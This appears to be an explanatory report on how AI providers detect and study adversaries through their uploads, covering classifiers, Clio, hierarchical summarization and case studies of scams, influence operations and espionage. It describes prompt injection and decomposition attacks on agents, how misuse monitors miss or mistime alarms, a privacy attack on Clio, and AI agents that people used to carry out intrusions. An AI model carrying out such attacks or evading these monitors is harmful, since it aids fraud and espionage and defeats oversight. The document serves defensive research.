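# What AI providers learn from adversaries' own uploads, and how they should use it

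## What an AI company can see of its users, and what threat intelligence is

In late 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, to edit status reports on covert operations against critics of the Chinese government, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

OpenAI's investigators could read those reports because commercial AI models mostly run on computers that belong to the company selling access to them (the provider). Anything a user wants the model to work on has to be sent there first. People who run propaganda campaigns, frauds, surveillance programmes and hacking operations use these services for much the same office work as everyone else, such as translating messages or tidying up reports. In doing so, they hand over plans, internal records and sometimes stolen data. Security staff call such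 a person or group a threat actor, or an adversary. An upload, in the broad sense used here, is anything a user gives the system, including typed words.

### What reaches the provider

The most obvious upload is the prompt, the request a user types. People can be careless in prompts. In a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait", very likely run from Cambodia against men in Indonesia, a few users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

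Pasted text tends to reveal more, because its author wrote it for colleagues or victims, not a chatbot. Workers in the same scam pasted in their correspondence with the men they were defrauding. They also had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the very end. Attached files can reveal even more. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They uploaded a report on their objectives, their strategies for swaying public opinion and their methods for building accounts that social networks would not detect.

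AI agents add material that nobody typed or attached. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands or search a database with little human help. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the traffic into eight stages. The user sends a request to a coordinating program, which looks up the available tools and forwards everything to the model. The model consults stored documents and memory if necessary, then sends back a plan for using the tools. The program runs them, collects the results, builds a new prompt from them, gets the model's final response and delivers it to the user. The middle stages can repeat many times. Because the results go back into the model, if an agent lists the folders on a hacked server and then decides what to open next, the list has passed through the provider's computers.

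*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one such case. A group whose methods and targets looked like those of Russian state espionage used AI to run commands on victims' systems and to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic didn't necessarily receive that much data, because an agent can write a script that copies a whole mailbox without any of the mail entering a prompt. The provider would then have the script and perhaps its error messages, but not the mail.

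Everything described so far is content, meaning what the user sent and what the model answered. Account data includes the name and email address on the account, payment details if the user pays, the network address of each connection, and the hours when the account is active. The language of a prompt is hard to classify as either, because the provider has to process the prompt to identify its language, but software can do this without any person reading the text.

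Content generally shows what somebody is doing, while account data helps show where they are and which accounts belong together. OpenAI used both to investigate an operation it called "Silver Lining Playbook", whose accounts drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts. The emails purported to come from a consultancy in Hong Kong. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which make a user's traffic seem to come from somewhere else. Each clue is weak on its own. For example, OpenAI does not allow access from China, so a harmless user there would also need a VPN. From the clues together, OpenAI concluded only that the accounts "likely" originated in China.

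Account data can also point to the wrong person. Software connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and can be stolen. In one group of intrusions that Anthropic investigated, an attacker used a key stolen from an earlier target to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The name and bill on such an account belong to the victim, so an investigator has to look at the content to tell that an intruder is using it.

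### How the view depends on the route

A provider sees the most of people who use its own app or website, because there it runs the model, manages the account and usually stores the conversation. Anthropic, for example, keeps inputs and outputs on all its consumer plans, including when a subscriber uses its coding agent.

Other companies use the programming interface, or API, to build a model into their own products. The provider's customer is then the developer, who may have thousands of users. The provider receives the developer's instructions to the model and whatever text the product passes along, but it has account data only for the developer. Alongside its ChatGPT accounts, the "Date Bait" network had one API customer, whose software automated part of the conversation with targets. Victims write much of the text that reaches the provider through an account like that. Some business customers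 also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing after it has answered, so investigators have little to review later.

When a cloud company hosts a model, the model's maker may not be able to see what users do with it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model maker's software into accounts the maker cannot enter, so the maker has no access to logs, prompts or outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic got an exception for its new model, Claude Fable 5. Customers who wanted the model had to agree that Bedrock would send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

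That arrangement is already out of date. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS sends no customer content to model makers. For Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps prompts and answers for a limited time, and its own staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. For Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model on the same service, AWS keeps nothing. The same prompt can therefore be open to review by Anthropic or by AWS, or be deleted almost immediately, depending on the model and where the user bought it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another arrangement, which the company is introducing for large customers, in which the data needed to detect misuse will sit in cloud storage that the customer controls.

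So Anthropic investigators who know a hacking group well from its accounts on Claude's own website would presumably not notice the same group on Bedrock unless AWS shared information with them.

Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. A user who runs one on private machines sends its maker neither content nor account data. If the user rents the machines, the host may see something, but the maker still doesn't. The Chinese reports on "cyber special operations" mention locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI knows about that part of the work only because someone pasted the reports into ChatGPT.

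### From logs to intelligence

At this point, a provider has logs, which record that a certain account sent certain text at a certain time. Investigators check and interpret these logs to produce threat intelligence, which is knowledge about who adversaries are, what they do and how they do it, gathered so that someone can act on it.

Ordinary rule enforcement uses the same logs only to decide whether an account broke the rules. If an enforcement team sees a request from "Date Bait" to translate a message from Chinese into Indonesian and recognises the fraud, it closes the account. The threat intelligence here is the description of the whole business that OpenAI pieced together. The scammers bought social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, moved their targets to the messaging app Telegram, and passed them between departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception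 Team" and "Supervisor Team". Advertising platforms and the police can use that description. OpenAI also reported that the scammers' inputs suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but wrote that it could not verify either figure.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out a working cycle of six steps:

1. Detect: automated tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources point investigators to suspicious activity.
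2. Investigate: they review the activity to learn what the user was doing and by what methods.
3. Attribute: where the evidence allows, they judge who is behind it.
4. Disrupt: the company bans the accounts.
5. Strengthen: staff use the findings to improve product safeguards, usage policies and classifiers, the automated models that score conversations for signs of misuse.
6. Share: when relevant, the company informs governments, other threat intelligence teams and the public.

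In practice, companies often don't complete the third step, and they can ban accounts without it. In October 2026 OpenAI closed a set of accounts whose users had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the company traced the accounts to Iran but did not identify the people or organisations responsible.

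The first step can also start with evidence from outside the chat logs. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes a tip that a suspected Chinese hacking group was emailing malicious attachments to the company's employees. Investigators examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. The account owners were asking about software vulnerabilities and about attachment names that would get past filters. A provider that relied only on its own classifiers might have missed these accounts, since a legitimate security researcher could ask many of the same questions.

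### Drafts and paperwork

OpenAI explained in the same 2024 report that its position differs from that of other internet companies because adversaries mostly used its models in the middle of their work. They already had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but had not yet released finished posts or malware. Email and internet providers are "upstream" of that point, and social networks are "downstream". A social network sees the posts and the accounts that publish them, while an AI company sees drafts, instructions and possibly internal paperwork.

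In a Russian-origin case from early 2026, one prompt produced a batch of seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One account had more than 600,000 followers, and the tweets' view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000. The accounts declared no connection to one another on X, but the prompt tied all six tweets to a single author. It did not show how the tweets got from that author to the accounts, and OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

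Internal paperwork can show more, because it can cover work done without the model. The Chinese team that uploaded its strategy also had ChatGPT edit a work report on Facebook, which discussed backup accounts and ways to keep the platform from noticing that the team's accounts were coordinated. Facebook's own staff would have had to infer those intentions from the accounts' behaviour. In October 2026, Russian operatives' updates to their bosses revealed more about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

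Any one provider may still see only a fragment of an adversary's activity, because adversaries use different models for different jobs, as OpenAI noted in February 2026. Paperwork written for a boss also records what the boss was told, which may not be what happened.

Agents are also making the 2024 description look dated, at least for hacking. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, from scouting the target to removing the data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. The provider may therefore see a break-in as it happens, not just the drafting stage.

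### A short history of the reports

Public reporting of this kind is less than three years old. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) began the company's series on 14 February. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and covered five campaigns that OpenAI had disrupted in three months. By October, the company had disrupted more than 20 operations that year. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025.

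The reports became routine in 2026. OpenAI published a long collection of cases in February, then shorter reports on one or two operations each. These included the June report on China, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. Anthropic's September report covered nine months of activity in seven areas, from influence operations to biological misuse.

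The companies choose what goes into these reports. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel misuse it found, rather than typical misuse. The reports are good evidence of what some adversaries do with AI, but not of how common it is, and they omit any operation that no provider detected.

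## Finding hostile accounts among ordinary ones

Investigators at an AI company cannot read everything, so they need some reason to examine one account rather than another. Many of those reasons come from classifiers. Others come from accounts the company has already banned, tips from outsiders, and anything adversaries leave in public view.

### Where leads come from

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or fine-tuned to detect a particular type of violation. Anthropic can run several of them during a conversation. They work best on harms the company anticipated, and Anthropic describes its threat intelligence programme partly as a safety net for harms that routine detection misses.

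Investigators can use one discovered account to find others. When Anthropic detected an account running a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, investigators used its indicators (traces that identify an operation, such as web domains) to map the rest of the operation. In a Chinese surveillance case, shared infrastructure led to a second group of accounts belonging to the same operator. One person in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing invented news. Anthropic expects that person to try again and has built detections based on how the accounts behaved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban.

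Some operations look ordinary even to someone who can see the drafts. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude produce daily material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Most of it read like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic found the account after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The group had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

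Anthropic knew from the tip where to look, and the group's reporting independently confirmed who was involved, which Anthropic might not have been able to establish from conversation logs alone. Its investigators then linked the user to Politology, a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. They removed the account and built automated detections from its behaviour. The user had explicitly told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories, so a classifier could in principle have detected this. Anthropic doesn't say whether one did.

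Competitors send tips too. OpenAI told Anthropic about a Kenyan operator who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and Anthropic then searched its own service for similar activity. It found an account requesting tweets in batches of exactly 50, many praising the energy minister. Still, most published cases did not begin with a tip. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, two began with one, and the company credits the other seven to its own detections or investigations.

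Adversaries also have to publish or send their work somewhere, and investigators can trace it back from there. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Phishing and scripting support* (2025), a ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes users who posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups.

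Timing can be as useful a clue as an address. On 11 September 2025, a set of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites' shared hosting let Anthropic connect about 70 of them to a single Claude account and trace the operation to a French advertising agency. A public lead can also turn out to be a small part of a larger operation. An inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community in Israel that accounts in Russia were promoting.

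Some matches are weak evidence, however. An X account in one of the Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts from an operation exposed the year before. OpenAI judged that this was not enough to connect the two operations, since anyone can copy a picture.

### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Tips and public evidence point to specific people, while a classifier has to screen every account. Because hostile accounts are so rare, even a very good classifier will flag mostly innocent people, a difficulty statisticians call the base-rate problem.

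In a hypothetical example, a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile. A classifier catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check then keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Hostile accounts | Innocent accounts | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
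| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

If staff opened the chats of everyone the classifier flagged, they would read those of about 100,000 innocent people to find 950 hostile accounts, or roughly 105 innocent people for each adversary. At ten minutes per account, that would keep about nine people busy for a year. If software did the second check and staff opened only the accounts it also flagged, they would read the chats of about 1,000 innocent people, slightly more than one per adversary. However, the second check would miss 95 hostile accounts, in addition to the 50 that the classifier never flagged.

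Catching more of the hostile accounts would barely improve the list of flagged accounts. A classifier that caught all 1,000, with the same rate of false flags, would still produce a list that was 99% innocent. Halving the false flags would nearly double the hostile share, to 1.9%. So knowing that a company's classifier catches 95% of misuse gives almost no indication of how many innocent people's accounts its staff will read. The true number of hostile accounts is unknown, but 1,000 is not an absurd guess, given that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in one year and called them a subset.

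The example also assumes one verdict per account. If the classifier instead judged each conversation separately, with the same 0.1% error rate, a user with 500 innocent conversations would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent.

In practice, the same kinds of people get wrongly flagged again and again. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, examined harmless conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. Some were requests for help with a CV, probably flagged because CVs are full of personal details and the classifiers also had to detect attempts to track people. Others were programming questions related to security, or discussions of creatures' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

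The second check can remove 99% of the false flags only if it makes different mistakes from the first, which probably requires different evidence. If both checks react to network security vocabulary, both will flag a network administrator, and a reviewer will end up reading that person's work.

### Reading histories in stages

The rest of the account's history provides different evidence. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a classifier that scores one exchange at a time can miss harm that exists only in aggregate. The Kenyan account is a real case of the same difficulty. Its operator used an identical procedure to advertise shops, so a single request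 for 50 casual-sounding tweets could have been ordinary marketing.

An account's history is usually too long for a person to read, and in early 2025 it was also too long for a model. Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic therefore had a model first condense each exchange, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a few hundred tokens describing what the user wanted and what happened. They then put hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, into a single prompt, and the model wrote a report on the overall pattern. The report assigned a level of harm and cited particular exchanges as evidence.

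Human review began only after that. A reviewer read the report and, if it seemed to show a violation, opened the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The company thus looks at more of an account only as grounds for suspicion grow, and many accounts never reach a human reader. How much of an account staff may read at the last stage also depends on what the company has promised users about human review.

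Anthropic staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered. These results are encouraging, but they come from the team that built the system and mostly concern the first step. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that reports on whole accounts are harder to grade. Their reviewers opened the underlying exchanges only when a report already looked bad, so they could catch false alarms but were unlikely to find adversaries whose reports looked fine.

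Per-user reports need privacy protection too. A page describing everything somebody has used Claude for could reveal more than any one conversation, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text.

### Looking at patterns instead of people

Anthropic designed Clio, which it made public in December 2024, to learn what people do with Claude without having staff read their chats. For each conversation, a model writes a short description, such as the topic, and leaves out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and uses these to group similar descriptions. Clio then discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary. Another model removes groups whose summaries still contain private information, so analysts see only the groups that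 are left.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the final groups. They estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider can afford to examine a lot of traffic.

Clio has helped staff find misuse that wasn't visible in single chats. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were a coordinated network and removed it. In another case, unusual traffic led to accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. Staff also ran Clio after launching a feature that let Claude operate a computer, and again before the 2024 American elections, since they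 didn't know what kinds of abuse to expect in either case.

For safety work, Anthropic uses a separate version of Clio with fewer privacy protections. It has no minimum group size or final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this version to users. When a group looks suspicious, authorised reviewers open the conversations. Clustering narrows down whose chats people read, but a person still reads them before a ban because Anthropic takes no automatic action on Clio's results alone.

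Clio is also much better suited to finding spammers than spies. It looks for similarities across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues write that it is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. A network of automated accounts forms a large, odd-looking group, but a careful adversary with one account and a varied workload may not form a group at all. Clio would presumably have been unlikely to find the Bangui account, which outside researchers found instead.

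Other AI companies have since built comparable systems, and Anthropic has renamed its own system Anthropic Insights. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. When the categories reveal prohibited uses, the company passes the aggregate figures to its Safeguards team, which handles misuse. Anthropic (2026) also reported that the categories depend on how researchers word their questions, and that a badly worded question can put conversations in a misleading category. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations.

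Summaries don't guarantee privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that made its summaries reveal medical details from artificial chats. Anthropic had commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose testers could not re-identify any user in the released data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out attackers who can both add conversations to the service and see the published results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring countermeasures. The attack requires some prior knowledge of the target, so it threatens particular people more than users in general. A provider should still treat aggregate results as sensitive, especially those from a safety version that lacks some of the protections.

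### A test of misuse monitors

Companies rarely publish error rates for their own detection systems, so outside tests are valuable. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduced one in October, with about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. Some contain a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Others contain a prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email, and the user may be the victim. The set also includes harmless transcripts and versions of the harmful ones in which the agent refuses.

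The researchers examined both whether and when a monitor raises the alarm. For each harmful transcript, they marked the window between when the agent first commits to something harmful and when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm counts as timely from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt someone who had done nothing yet, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

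They compared 17 monitor set-ups, most of them language models with different instructions and different views of the transcript. The table gives results for four, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model, with the threshold set so that at most 10% of harmless transcripts trigger an alarm.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Split tasks: flagged | Split tasks: flagged in time | Injections: flagged | Injections: flagged in time |
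|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full history; the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | over the limit | over the limit |
| Full history; the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The first and third rows differ mainly in whether the monitor sees the history, and seeing it raises detection of split tasks from 78% to 94%. This is good evidence for reading whole conversations. But history alone isn't enough. The monitor in the second row did very well on split tasks but could barely tell injected transcripts from harmless ones, and no threshold kept its false alarms under 10%.

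Every set-up timed its alarms poorly on split tasks. The best raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts, and nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. When they set the thresholds on separate data, the share of harmful split-task transcripts with a timely first alarm fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Bad timing is a serious problem for a company that wants to stop an agent during a theft, but it matters less to an investigator who reads the logs the next day.

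Refusals are a similar case. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, which is reasonable for a system that blocks conversations, since the agent did no harm. But a threat intelligence investigator may need to see refused requests. The user in Bangui asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, but the request still reveals a lot about the user.

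The benchmark's creators acknowledge its limits. One model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated every tool. Language models marked where harm began in the split tasks, and when a second model labelled 40 of these transcripts, the two chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. A monitor that scores well can probably catch unintentional violations, but the creators say the scores don't measure how well it resists deliberate evasion. Because the test treats each transcript separately, it also cannot show whether a monitor would recognise one campaign spread over several accounts.

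The 10% limit on false alarms is the biggest obstacle to applying these scores to a real service. It is workable in a collection where harmful transcripts are common, but in the hypothetical service with 100 million accounts, it would mean flagging about ten million innocent people.

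## What adversaries' uploads have revealed

What investigators learn from a hostile account depends mainly on which part of the work its user gave the model. In the published cases, companies have learned how operations are organised, what their business records contain, how they instruct staff or sell their services, whom they target, and how their hackers work. Some of this was already public, or outsiders could have found it with enough patience, so an upload's value depends on how much new information it adds.

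### Organisation and management

In October 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts, apparently based in Russia, whose users mostly had ChatGPT write reports to an unidentified superior and seldom asked it for propaganda. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after one of the group's fake identities. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) lists Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru among the operation's targets.

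The operators apparently used the fake identity, "Mia Clark", to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Locally recruited employees interviewed experts for the centre and wrote most of its original material. OpenAI concluded that they did not know they were working for a Russian group. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that this was the most complex attempt to run a front that OpenAI had disrupted in two and a half years of this work.

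The operators wrote in their internal memos that they ran the centre. An outsider could not have learned this from the centre's website. Real researchers had written most of the site's content in good faith, so it probably had few of the flaws that reveal a fake.

They also claimed responsibility for a hoax in Peru, saying that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in the name of Lima's regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Huo found a report in the Peruvian outlet *Extra* that one such event took place. After a Polish site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support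 for Bandera.

Readers of the public coverage would have seen only a school's odd choice of hero and a politician's reaction to it. OpenAI learned about the forged email, and the reason for sending it, from the operators' own account. It rated the operation 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had not disrupted an operation at that level before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI could not accept their list of successes without checking it.

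OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a specific group, though Antoniuk reported that the company saw signs of a connection to Politology, the former Wagner branch. Anthropic had linked its user in Bangui to the same organisation. If both companies are right, each saw the network operating on a different continent, and neither could have seen both operations from its own logs.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that the Russians, like other office workers, were using AI as a shortcut, but "in this case it helped get them caught".

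Chinese operators had written similar documents a year earlier. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments, and then performance reviews describing this work to their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). People who post out of conviction don't normally have performance reviews, so the documents are good evidence that these operators were doing a job. That's hard to establish from posts alone, because sincere enthusiasts also post often and repeat one another.

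But a review doesn't necessarily identify the employer, since government offices and private contractors both review their staff. Vocabulary can help a little. In a group of Chinese accounts that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", users asked for assessments of how protests, school bullying and police incidents might affect public opinion. Their terms were typical of people who work with China's public security system. One user described the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a common Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI still could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

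Sometimes the main thing uploads reveal is how a group divides its work. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI described a scheme to obtain remote jobs under false identities. Core operators tried to automate CV writing, asked about tools for tracking applications, and wrote job advertisements to recruit contractors in different parts of the world. Some signs pointed to operators in Africa who posed as applicants, and the scheme also recruited people in North America to run laptops for the operators. An employer who received one of the CVs would have seen a single candidate, but knowing about the helpers gives employers and the police something else to look for, such as one address that receives laptops for several new employees.

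### Business records

The "Date Bait" scammers left a record of nearly their whole business in ChatGPT. Their ads promoted a high-end dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where he heard about two dating platforms with invented members. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete paid "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers made up a final fee for the "kill". One letter shared with ChatGPT demanded 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, to correct a nonexistent data processing error. Judging by the messages they pasted in, the scammers blocked a victim once he had sent the maximum possible amount, and marked his case closed.

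Anyone in the target audience could see the ads. A victim could have shown the police his messages, but he would not have known that the receptionist and the mentor belonged to different departments, or how many other men they were talking to. The scammers' daily reports listed all the victims together. Police would otherwise have to assemble that list from separate complaints, and many victims of romance fraud are presumably too embarrassed to make one. The "kill" values were sums not yet paid, so the reports could also identify men who might have been helped by a timely warning.

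The records also contained clues about who ran the scam. Workers asked ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A few users, including those who gave their occupation as "scammer", identified themselves as scam workers in Cambodia. Both details fit earlier public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations in that country. OpenAI thought the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main source on the scam's impact was the scammers' own inputs.

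In "False Witness", another Cambodian scam in the same OpenAI report, the uploads added less. The scammers approached people who had already lost money to fraud and posed as lawyers who could recover it for a fee. They invented at least six law firms and impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm issued public warnings. Investigators found no state bar licences for the fake firms, and some of the firms' street addresses did not appear to exist, which a suspicious client could also have discovered with a few searches.

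OpenAI also learned from the accounts that the scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, and that they forged bar membership cards with it. They drew up confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. These details are useful to AI companies deciding which requests to refuse and to anyone who advises fraud victims, but OpenAI would not have needed them to identify the firms as fake.

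### Manuals, sales pitches and proposals

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a Chinese state security bureau's manual on using AI. The manual suggests that somebody at the bureau wanted colleagues to use AI routinely, whereas a few prompts from staff could have been one officer's experiments. It's weaker evidence that colleagues did so, since staff may ignore instructions. An AI company can still use such a document to work out which tasks to watch for. Social networks would have had little chance of finding the manual, because a security agency has no reason to post internal guidance there.

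Groups write sales material for customers, so they tend to say plainly what they offer. The Malaysian election platform that Anthropic found had its own marketing. Such material helps investigators establish intent, which is often the hardest thing to infer from logs. Any political consultancy could ask a model to sort voters by district or draft campaign messages, but a sales pitch may make clear what the seller intends. Sellers exaggerate, though, and a pitch can't establish whether anyone bought the service or whether it changed any votes.

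A sales pitch is more credible when it matches the seller's observed activity. In 2025, a Chinese operation used OpenAI's models to produce what looked like marketing materials, which claimed that it ran fake social media campaigns and used deception to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI found that these claims matched the operation's online activity (Connecticut Public, 2025). The materials also helped to narrow down what kind of actor was behind that activity. Outsiders could see the activity too, but a fake profile that befriends strangers might belong to a fraudster, a propagandist or a spy.

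Another Chinese group, in an operation that OpenAI called "Peer Review", claimed that its tool monitored social media and sent the Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. Its members used ChatGPT to write descriptions of the tool suitable for sales pitches and to debug code. Since they were debugging code, they had presumably at least begun to build the tool, which the descriptions alone wouldn't show. OpenAI still called this only an "apparent" surveillance operation. It thought the group had also used, or tried to use, another American company's model, so OpenAI probably couldn't see all of the work.

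Proposals can reveal what some officials or their contractors want to build before there is any product for journalists or human rights groups to discover. According to OpenAI, Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system that would track the travel of people they categorised as high-risk and connected to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The "Tech and Tariffs" users wanted a concept for software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and offered no ideas for collecting it. Neither request establishes that a working system exists.

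### Targets and victims

Propagandists often name their targets because they need the model to write about them. Users in the June 2026 operation that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon" asked ChatGPT for public information on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and for short comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write the insults. The users also tried to harass several other Chinese political commentators. Someone who receives a hundred insults on X can't easily tell whether they come from a hundred people or one office. Li was targeted by more than one source, because the law enforcement user who wrote about "cyber special operations" had targeted him too.

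In other cases, the requested information is harmless, but it matters who wants it. The "Silver Lining Playbook" users asked ChatGPT about American individuals, online forums, the locations of federal buildings and face-swapping software. The locations are hardly secret, but a group is worth reporting when it asks for them while also hiding its own location, writing to American officials from a dubious consultancy and asking how to change a face on video.

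In the suspected Russian espionage case, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the hackers had attacked, scouted or planned to attack. They included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group showed a recurring interest in military drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied the parts, and what the company planned to release next.

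A company that discovers a break-in learns about its own loss. Other firms in the drone supply chain can learn from the combined list that they are probably of interest too, even if nobody has attacked them yet. But the list mixes plans with results, so an organisation's name on it does not prove that the hackers got in.

Stolen data is better evidence of a breach than the hackers' own claims. One group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. When a criminal group said it could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, Anthropic reported this as the group's claim.

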